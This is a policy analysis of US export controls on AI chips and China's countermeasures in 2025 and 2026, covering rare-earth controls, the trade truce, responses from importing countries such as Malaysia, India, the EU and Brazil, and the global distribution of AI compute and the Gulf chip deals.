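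Beijing went further when BIS warned companies in May 2025 against using Huawei's Ascend chips. The Commerce Ministry said that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measures might be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The 2021 law lets a Chinese company sue in a Chinese court if someone harms it by applying another country's discriminatory restrictions. If a Malaysian operator cancelled an order for Ascend chips because of the BIS warning, Huawei could try to sue it in China, which would worry an operator with customers or property there. If the operator kept the order, it would risk American penalties.

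The complaint about interference fits the November 2026 rule better, since that rule limits what Chinese companies can rent in other countries. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry also called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's term for applying a country's law to conduct abroad. The foreign direct product rule plainly does this. Neither ministry answered BIS's claim that chips were reaching Chinese companies through other countries.

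In October 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI products. China's Commerce Ministry replied that these companies had always been committed to safe and reliable services, according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Beijing is badly placed to object to such restrictions in principle, since it had already told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, according to a November 2025 Reuters report.

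### Why China wants its own chips

Chinese buyers have reason to consider American supplies unreliable. Chinese cloud companies lost access to the H100 in 2022, the H800 in 2023 and the H20 in April 2025, when Washington began requiring licenses for it too. Washington eased its restrictions on the H20 that summer and made H200 sales possible in January 2026, but the defense bill now before Congress could add new conditions.

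Permission to buy American chips gives China little reassurance either. In Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), Yao Xu and Li Chenyao argue that a complete cutoff could speed up Chinese efforts to replace American chips, whereas limited sales could keep competitors in "a long-term follower position". David Sacks defended H200 sales on similar grounds.

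Self-reliance is official policy in China. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in several core technologies, including integrated circuits. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that China needed AI hardware and basic software under its own control. Officials have also discouraged companies from buying chips that Washington would let Nvidia sell them.

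China's policy of self-reliance predates the American controls on AI chips. China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 program, published the following year, aimed to replace foreign technology in many industries. The controls, which began in 2022, made self-reliance more urgent and gave Chinese chip designers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Beijing would probably have pursued self-reliance without them, so looser American rules are unlikely to end the policy.

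### A Chinese reading of the March 2026 draft

Yao and Li give the fullest version of the charge that Washington exploits a chokepoint. Their main evidence is the draft chip rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026. They report that its lowest and highest thresholds, 1,000 and 200,000 chips, referred to Nvidia's GB300. In quantity, the draft was fairly generous. At about the same TPP per chip as the B300, 1,000 GB300s come to 60 million TPP, more than twice what the diffusion rule let one buyer import in a year without a license. The top threshold is about 12 billion TPP, equivalent to 760,000 H100s.

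Yao and Li object to the conditions. They expected that a buyer of more than 1,000 chips would have had to tell Washington what the data center was for, who was renting it and even how the models were designed. American officials might also have claimed the right to inspect servers and operating logs. Their example is Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. Yao and Li think Washington would have increasingly treated Nscale's European sites as an American "enclave".

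Much of this is inference from news reports about a draft that the government never published, and several of the harsher details are based on existing BIS practice. The charge of commercial gain is better supported, because the draft tied the largest purchases to investment in the United States. Yao and Li see a model for this in the United Arab Emirates, which agreed to remove Huawei equipment and pledged about $1.4 trillion for American energy and AI projects over ten years. They also quote Saif Khan, a former Biden official, who worried that the administration wanted leverage over allies rather than security. President Trump's December 2025 statement that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds from H200 sales to China also supports the charge, since such a payment does not reduce the security risk from the chips.

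The two researchers forecast that American gatekeeping could split AI development into a closed camp around the United States and another that has to develop independently. The Emirati deal is some evidence against this, because the UAE gave up Chinese equipment to get the chips. The forecast is more plausible for countries that cannot meet such terms, but they are also the least able to develop AI independently.

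Yao and Li discuss evasion of the American rules more openly than the ministries do. They describe companies such as Megaspeed exploiting grey areas in those rules by installing chips in Malaysia and renting the computing power to foreign customers.

### Open models and a new organization

China's alternative for other countries starts with free, open-weight models. A developer in Nairobi who downloads one can adapt it and run it for years, and neither Washington nor Beijing can take it back. If she sends queries to a closed American model instead, the company can cut her off or raise the price. The advantage of open weights does not depend on trusting the Chinese government.

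She still needs chips to run the model, though, and those are likely to be American. She also has no claim on the next version. Alibaba launched its flagship model Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights, so a foreign company that wants to use it has to depend on Alibaba much as it would depend on OpenAI. Other Chinese developers still publish strong models, and nobody can withdraw what users have already downloaded. But publishing weights is a business decision, and companies may stop once they have a lead to protect or investors who want a return.

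The Chinese government presents openness as a principle. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025 three days after the American AI Action Plan, called for more computing infrastructure, open-source cooperation and help for developing countries. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, again urged countries to encourage open source and oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programs and seminars over five years, AI application centers with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These could be useful, but 5,000 places is only 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, and the offers cover skills and applications rather than chips.

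Beijing also has an organization to promote its approach. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the July 2025 conference where China presented the action plan. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries including China signed the founding agreement. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Brazil among the founders.

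Joining does not put a country in a Chinese technology sphere. Indonesia and Brazil could import American AI chips without a license when they signed. Four months later, BIS put both on its list of five diversion risks, but gave no indication that their membership was a reason.

Xi called for recognition of the UN's important role, but his government set up WAICO outside the UN system. Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023 and saying that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI.

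### China's own means of pressure

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift. Two of the metals, dysprosium and terbium, go into the high-performance magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

In December 2024, a day after BIS expanded its chip controls, China's Commerce Ministry stopped nearly all exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. It also banned exports of dual-use goods, those with civilian and military uses, to American military users. In April 2025, days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, the ministry began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Licensing lets officials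 restrict supply without announcing a ban, because they can take longer to process applications. That May, Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it lacked rare-earth magnets.

The third step, in October 2025, closely resembled the American rules that Beijing condemns. The ministry added five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. A German company selling a magnet that met this threshold to a Dutch customer would have needed Beijing's permission. The ministry also said it would review applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

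China has also restricted individual American companies. In April 2025, it put 16 US entities on its export control list and barred Chinese exporters from sending them dual-use goods. It put 11 on its unreliable entity list, which bars them from trading with China or making new investments there (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*, 2026).

Chip companies have also faced antitrust cases. In December 2024 China's market regulator began investigating Nvidia over its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. The regulator had approved the deal in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American export controls later stopped some of those sales, so Nvidia could break that condition by obeying US law. The regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025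 and opened a case against Qualcomm, another American chip designer, the next month. The Financial Times reported around then that customs officers were stepping up checks on imports of Nvidia's chips.

All this makes it hard for Beijing to condemn economic coercion in general. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Commerce Ministry think tank, defends the controls as a way to protect national security and prevent greater international instability. This explains the ban on supplying American military users, but not why civilian buyers in the United States lost access to gallium the day after a new American chip rule.

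A better defense is that Washington acted first, and the dates largely support it. But China's April 2025 license requirement applied to exports to every country, so Japanese and European manufacturers suffered from a dispute between Beijing and Washington. Three months earlier, China had complained that American controls harmed third parties in the same way. China's controls also give buyers a reason to look for other suppliers, just as American chip controls do for Chinese buyers. The Trump administration's minerals agreements are one result.

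### The truce and the affiliates rule

The October 2025 controls came ten days after BIS published the affiliates rule. Until then, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed by name. The new rule automatically applied the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, according to the Federal Register. Holdings were added together, so a chip designer owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would be restricted even if it was not listed itself. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would reduce license applications by only 245, but the estimate does not count sales that exporters would have dropped rather than apply for a license.

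Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025 and agreed to a truce. BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from November 10, and China paused its October controls for about the same period. According to the White House, China also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies. The bargain weakened both governments' claims that their controls were necessary for national security, since the United States suspended its rule in return for minerals and China paused its controls in return for concessions.

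BIS had written the suspension so that the rule would return automatically on November 10, 2026, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the rule on hold until January 10, 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended its own pause to the same date. The ban on gallium and related materials has a slightly later schedule.

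| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | On hold until January 10, 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth controls | On hold until January 10, 2027 |
| China's measures against 16 and 11 listed US entities | On hold until January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | On hold until January 27, 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licenses for seven rare earths | In force |
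| China's ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |

While China's export controls on 16 U.S. entities are suspended, Chinese exporters still have to apply for a license to export to them, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

The truce has not stopped either side from adding restrictions in other areas. In August 2026, China responded to American telecommunications rules by tightening export controls on drones and their components and putting six US entities on a countermeasure list. The Commerce Ministry called these steps "overall restrained", according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). BIS released its rule on remote access on November 16, a week after both governments extended the truce and three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in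 Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders left the dispute over AI chips unresolved.

On November 24, a week after threatening countermeasures over that rule, the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension of the gallium ban, but only for a short period. Beijing evidently did not think the rule was worth ending the truce over at that point. Both governments can let their paused measures return in January. Trump and Xi are expected to meet before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

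## The case of the importing countries

Most governments that rely on imported AI chips want to do business with both the United States and China. They ask for rules that will still apply when a data center being built today opens. They see dependence on either country as a risk, and many are paying for national or regional computing capacity to guard against it. Officials seldom make the whole argument at once, but parts of it appear in statements from Southeast Asia, Europe, India and Brazil.

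The complaint about predictability is well founded. A Malaysian company that began planning a large data center in late 2024 could have imported any number of H100s without a US license. Over the next two years, BIS published a country cap and then declined to enforce it, the Commerce Department drafted new conditions and withdrew them, and in November 2026 BIS issued a rule requiring licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia. A large data center can take two years or more to build, so the company could have faced all these changes before it turned on any servers.

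China offers little more certainty. Its mineral controls hurt manufacturers in countries that had no part in its dispute with Washington, and it has warned foreign companies that helping to carry out American measures against Huawei's chips may break Chinese law.

Importing countries have three main strategies: buying from both powers, joining one of them in return for better terms, and building capacity at home. Most governments mix them.

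### Buying from both: Southeast Asia

American and Chinese technology companies have pledged billions of dollars to Southeast Asia. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) attributes part of the region's appeal to its professed neutrality, which let it combine American computing power with Chinese demand. The November 2026 rule directly targets that combination.

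Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved data center and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), which *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) puts at 35.2% of all approved investment. Across all industries, American investors accounted for about 60 billion ringgit and Chinese investors for about 38 billion, so alienating either group would hurt Malaysia.

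The share of demand that comes from Chinese companies is harder to establish. An unnamed source in Shanghai, a former manager of a Malaysian data center project, told Mustaffa that operators may have reserved half of their contracted electricity for Chinese clients. The source also thought that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new rule. These are one person's estimates, and they concern contracts rather than use. Operators sign for more power than they need because they want to lock in the price, and the profit can outweigh the penalty for not using it. Malaysia's 117 data center projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, more than the roughly 20,000 that all of Peninsular Malaysia drew at its 2024 peak, so much of that capacity evidently does not exist yet.

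Investors have already reacted, though the government has not yet had to. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective". He expects projects that depend on Chinese customers, or have no clear way to comply with the rule, to struggle for funding. Data centers with a broader mix of customers may do better.

#### How the four governments responded

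Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators on November 18 to comply with the new rule. He said it would give investors "clear direction", but he planned to ask Washington what it meant for licensing and for services to third parties. He also questioned the suspicion behind the rule, saying that Malaysia had received no evidence that data center tenants had re-exported chips in breach of US rules and that "we cannot simply accuse", AsiaOne reports.

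Six days later BIS put the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related entities on the Entity List. Malaysia's trade ministry in effect applied the American list, which it had no part in drawing up, by instructing operators not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them with services.

Malaysia had already begun to address some of Washington's concerns in its own law. In July 2025 it started requiring a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips, but the requirement did not cover renting. On November 12, 2026, four days before BIS released its rule, the trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data center operations, including how they use high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could also cover renting, and Malaysia rather than the United States would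 do the monitoring.

Singapore did more to defend its reputation. Within hours of the announcement, two ministries issued a joint statement calling the country a trusted international business hub with a strong rule of law. They said they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. They were also talking to US authorities about how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies".

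*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) says the rule creates a "two-tier operating environment", in which a Singaporean cloud company needs a license for chips that Amazon can install in the same city without one. A government can accept controls aimed at China and still object to a rule that puts its own companies at a disadvantage against American competitors.

Singapore also distinguishes between its own laws and those of the United States. Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore had no obligation to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, though it expected companies to take them into account. The November statement likewise promised action against those who "flout our laws". For example, Singapore is investigating possible false declarations over server purchases, which would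 be an offense there regardless of US law. According to Garekar, its home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help with its investigations despite repeated requests. If so, the United States has listed Singapore as a diversion risk after giving it little help in investigating diversion. Still, Megaspeed has its headquarters in Singapore, and a company can conceal who its customers are even in a country with good courts.

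Thailand was the most openly cooperative. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule and did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" of American goods to China. Thailand would look more closely at data centers, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). Indonesia said only that it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it might affect operations and investment.

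None of these first responses included a threat to retaliate or to buy Chinese chips instead. That fits with importers having few alternatives for now, but it is weak evidence about their longer-term plans, because a government hoping to get a US license soon has little reason to reveal an interest in Huawei.

#### Malaysia's Huawei announcement

On May 19, 2025, six days after BIS warned companies about Huawei's Ascend chips, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching announced that Malaysia would be the first country to activate Ascend-powered AI servers "at national scale". Bloomberg reported that the plan was for 3,000 units by 2026, and that DeepSeek would also make one of its models available. If "units" meant single chips, the project would have been small, with less computing power than 3,000 H100s.

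The political reaction was much larger. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, posted that the full Chinese stack had arrived, as he had been warning. A day after the speech, Teo's office told Bloomberg, without explanation, that it was retracting her remarks about Huawei. The trade ministry then described the project as a private company's initiative that the government had neither developed nor endorsed. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the Malaysian government had not bought any.

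Both sides of the American debate can cite this episode. Sacks took it as proof that China would fill any gap the United States left. But the diffusion rule's caps never applied to Malaysia, and the Malaysian government distanced itself from the project within days, which suggests that Washington had considerable leverage without the caps. Since Huawei denied making any sale, the episode provides little evidence of how many chips the company could have delivered.

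Buying from both powers has been easier in other technologies. Malaysia's first 5G mobile network uses equipment from Sweden's Ericsson, and the operator of its second chose the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE. With AI chips, Malaysia has mostly used American hardware to serve Chinese customers, which the November 2026 rule makes harder.

### Joining one side for better terms: India

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest example of a country taking a side. It agreed to remove Huawei equipment and invest heavily in the United States in return for chips. India has moved toward the United States more gradually and given up less.

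In February 2025, a month after the diffusion rule put India in the middle tier, President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi agreed to draw up a roadmap for building American AI infrastructure in India. The roadmap was to identify obstacles to financing, powering and connecting large data centers. In a joint statement on trade in February 2026, the two countries said they would significantly increase trade in technology products, including graphics processing units, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. India joined the Pax Silica coalition the same month.

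It is unclear how much these agreements improved access. Indian companies can import any number of AI chips without a license, but so can companies in Poland and Mexico, because BIS dropped the caps for everyone. India is also not on the list of five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Its relations with Washington may have helped, but Singapore was listed despite having signed the Pax Silica declaration two months before India. A country that sides with the United States gets a chance to make its case, and perhaps investment, but Washington can still change the terms without consulting it.

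The Indian government subsidizes access to AI chips for startups and researchers through the IndiaAI Mission, which it approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. By late 2025, private data center companies had committed about 38,000 chips to the program, most of them American, and users could rent one for less than a dollar an hour. Because the companies own the hardware, the government provides this access without building a national data center of its own.

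India's attitude to Chinese models is equally practical. In January 2025 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the country would host DeepSeek's open-weight models on Indian servers, where users could try them without sending data to China. A Chinese model running on American chips in India does not fit neatly into either technology sphere.

### Building at home: the European Union and Brazil

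The European Union objected to the diffusion rule on the day BIS released it. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioners responsible for technology and trade, said they were concerned about restrictions on selected member states and their companies. They argued that letting the EU buy advanced chips without limits was in America's interest, because the union was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

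Other critics objected that the rule treated partners such as Portugal, a NATO member, as secondary. *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), by the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, lists this among the main objections. It also describes proposals from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment to enlarge the top group and let countries move up by showing that they complied with security standards. The proposals would have answered much of the complaint about predictability, since a government would have known what it had to do. They would not have fully satisfied Brussels, because the single market would still have had two classes of member until the last country qualified.

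The division would also have conflicted with the EU's plans to build data centers. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and aimed to raise €20 billion for them. Poland and the three Baltic states, all in the middle tier, later bid jointly to host one. With B300s, such a site would have had a TPP of 6 billion, more than seven times the diffusion rule's cap for a whole country and above the 2027 limit for an approved national operator.

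The Commission also wants more European cloud services. It announced plans for a law on cloud and AI development and aims to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market and European providers about 15%. Besides supply, there is also worry that American law could give US authorities access to European data. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's approval, though he said this had not happened.

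In a joint statement with Washington in August 2025, however, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American chips for its data centers. It also planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, and Washington said it would try to facilitate the exports once these were in place. The EU is therefore combining two of the strategies, building at home and accepting American conditions to get the chips.

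#### Brazil

Brazil has tried to build AI capacity at home without making such a bargain. Its government presented a 23-billion-real AI plan in 2024. One part of the effort, worth about one billion reais, would expand public computing capacity for AI at the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, expects this expansion could need thousands of AI chips. The government has also created the Redata incentives to attract private data centers.

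BIS's list of five now affects both. Brazil is the only Latin American country on it (Lucas, 2026, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*). The diffusion rule would have let the laboratory buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. The November 2026 rule requires a license for any number, unless an exception applies. Although the new rule has no cap, it is therefore stricter for a small public buyer in Brazil than the diffusion rule, which the Trump administration called overly bureaucratic. The license requirement also applies to private Brazilian companies that want to use the Redata incentives, but not to American companies that build beside them.

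According to Queiroz, BIS did not identify any Brazilian company involved in diversion or give evidence of a case in Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason for Brazil's listing is a project at the port of Pecém, in the northeastern state of Ceará. The columnist Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, also points to a data center in Ceará for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. This is informed guesswork, but it would explain why Brazil is on a list where it otherwise looks out of place. BIS's exemption for recommender systems should cover the ranking of TikTok's videos, but ByteDance also develops language models.

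Brazil's government responded cautiously at first. On November 17, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported that the government was assessing the impact of US restrictions on chip imports. A week later, *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump* (Galão, 2026) named chips among the causes of a renewed quarrel between Lula and Trump.

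In September, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva rejected an American proposal for priority access to Brazil's critical minerals, calling it "unacceptable for a country to have priority over our nation's mineral wealth", according to Xinhua's *Brazil's Lula rejects U.S. critical minerals proposal* (2026). He said foreign companies were welcome if they processed the minerals in Brazil. This position is consistent, but it leaves Brazil with less to offer when it needs American licenses.

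### How independent "sovereign" compute is

Governments often call such projects sovereign compute, meaning computing power under national control, but most of it still runs on American chips. JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer, in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors. The French company SiPearl has designed a European processor, Rhea1, but it is a general-purpose chip rather than a substitute for Nvidia's, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. Queiroz calls Brazil's position a contradiction because the country wants its own AI capacity but depends on chips whose sale another government can restrict.

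American control also continues after the chips are delivered. Operators need a license to rent computing power to Chinese customers, and Nvidia requires some foreign operators to use tracking software. Both requirements make it harder to call the computing capacity "sovereign."

Owning chips protects an importing country against some dangers but not others. If an American cloud company ends its service, the customer can lose access the same day. If Washington stops selling chips, a government with its own data center can keep using the ones it has. Those chips will gradually fail and fall behind newer models, but the government has perhaps several years to negotiate or find another supplier. It can also decide who uses the chips first in a shortage and keep sensitive records away from foreign cloud companies.

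The comparison with insurance is fair in that sense. A few thousand chips could run a government's translation, health or tax services and support university research, but they would not replace the commercial cloud for a whole economy or keep a country near the frontier of model development. The protection also lasts only as long as the owner can get spare parts and software updates, both of which may come from the United States.

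A country's protection against a sudden cutoff depends on the model as well as the hardware. A ministry with its own data center can still lose access to a closed American model, but not to an open-weight model it has downloaded. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the safest arrangement may be a Chinese model running on American chips. Washington's export program excludes that combination, and Beijing would prefer that importing countries use Huawei chips.

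## Who has gained access to compute since the rule was dropped

Since May 2025, companies in most middle-tier countries have been free to buy far more AI chips than the diffusion rule would have allowed, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have received licenses for large purchases. Yet the United States has taken a growing share of the world's new compute. Some Gulf and Asian projects would have exceeded the rule's country caps, but the rule allowed exemptions, and several of the largest projects might have qualified.

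### Where AI compute is and who owns it

Governments often don't know how many AI chips their countries hold. Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that officials were struggling to enforce US controls because they lacked proper records of chip customers. Malaysia has asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

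The best estimates of AI compute by country come from the research group Epoch AI, which uses customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so these records show where many of them go next. Epoch also counts the chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, which leaves roughly 18% for every other country. The US share reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

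Other countries may have received more compute even as the American share grew. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the share going outside the United States fell from 28% to 22% in a year of such growth, deliveries there would still have roughly doubled. This estimate is rough because the 28% is an average since 2022 rather than the share just before the Commerce Department dropped the rule.

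Customs records also miss chips that are smuggled onward after import. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports a large mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese records of the two countries' trade in servers, so some of the chips that Malaysia appears to have may be in China.

Epoch's separate list of computing clusters gives a similar split between the two leading countries. The United States has 77.6% of the combined performance of the 482 clusters with a known location and speed, and China has 10.8% (Visuals for Humans, *Compute Power by Geography*). But Epoch estimated in 2025 that its list covered only 10–20% of world capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information is public.

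#### Ownership

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates ownership from worldwide sales of Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon chips, using company disclosures and analysts' reports to assign the chips to buyers. It converts the chips into H100 equivalents by comparing their 8-bit speeds. This method covers much more of the world's stock than a list of known sites, but it leaves a significant minority of chips in an "other" category and excludes smuggled chips.

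Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies rent some of it to others. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, get most of their computing power from cloud companies.

The customs estimates count an Amazon data center in Mumbai as Indian, while the ownership estimates count it as American. India's government can tax and regulate the site and cut off its power, but Amazon decides who may rent the chips, and the US government decides whether Amazon can replace them. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) makes the same distinction across the whole supply chain and warns that neither a company's headquarters nor its location is enough to give a government control.

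Researchers at Oxford have tried to measure where cloud compute is located and who owns it. They count cloud regions, the physical hubs from which providers such as Amazon and Alibaba serve customers, and use public information to identify which offer AI chips. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, describes the method. *人工智能计算主权* (AI compute sovereignty), by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, distinguishes the location of compute from the nationality of the companies that own it. The researchers found AI data centers in just 33 countries, with only a handful in Africa and in South America, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

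A count of cloud regions shows where customers can rent AI chips, but a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with 100,000. The count also leaves out private clusters, so it cannot be used to calculate any country's share of world capacity.

### The Gulf agreements

President Trump visited the Gulf the same week the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the diffusion rule. On May 15, 2025, he and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a ten-square-mile AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would use 5 gigawatts of power, starting with a 1-gigawatt first phase. G42, an Emirati technology group, would build the campus and operate it with American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the campus the largest such project outside the United States and says nearly half the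 world's people live within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE.

The number of chips was not in the announcement, but Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building in the UAE would get the rest.

The conditions covered security and investment. The two governments promised to strengthen checks on customers, and reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE also agreed to finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. This condition probably slowed the first shipments. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS issued the first licenses under the agreement, for American companies' projects, only after the UAE made firm plans to invest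 a matching amount.

Saudi Arabia's deal was more commercial. Its sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, the day before Trump arrived. Nvidia said Humain planned to buy several hundred thousand advanced chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Humain also announced a $10 billion venture with AMD. Saudi buyers still needed export licenses, so these plans did not yet give Humain access to the chips.

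#### Licenses since then

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in November 2025 that the company had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, into the UAE under the Biden administration. In September 2025 the Commerce Department licensed Microsoft to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the combined amount equals about 26,000 H100s.

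In November 2025 the department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, or equivalent chips, if they met security and reporting requirements. Each allowance comes to about 2.1 billion TPP, equivalent to about 133,000 H100s. That is far more than Microsoft's total, and the chips would belong to local companies rather than an American one. But 35,000 chips is only about a third of the 100,000 a year that Reuters had reported for G42.

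In the same week, Humain announced a 500-megawatt data center with Elon Musk's company xAI and plans with Amazon for up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh. The license for 35,000 chips would cover only a small part of those plans.

#### What was running by late 2026

Khazna, G42's data center company, had finished two buildings for the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The buildings will provide 200 megawatts of computing capacity, but Khazna was only starting to test their power, cooling and equipment, so the campus was not yet serving customers. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports that Khazna was preparing to hand over another 100 megawatts in Ajman.

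Other chips in the UAE were already running, including those Microsoft brought in under its earlier licenses. *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (CairoScene, August 2026) reported on the expansion of Aleria, a smaller Emirati operator. The expansion includes a data center in the United States, so some of Aleria's chips may be there. There is much less public evidence of the chips Humain is running in Saudi Arabia than of those it plans to buy.

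War has also affected the UAE's access to compute. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centers there in March 2026, and some of their services were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces then named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that planners were replacing the campus with smaller sites around the country, some possibly underground. Reuters could not establish whether the UAE had approved the plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

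### Would the caps have stopped these projects?

About 13,000 of Nvidia's current B300 chips would fill the diffusion rule's country cap. Each chip draws up to 1.4 kilowatts, and Epoch estimates that a data center needs about twice as much power as its chips alone. A country's whole allowance would therefore fit in one data center of about 37 megawatts.

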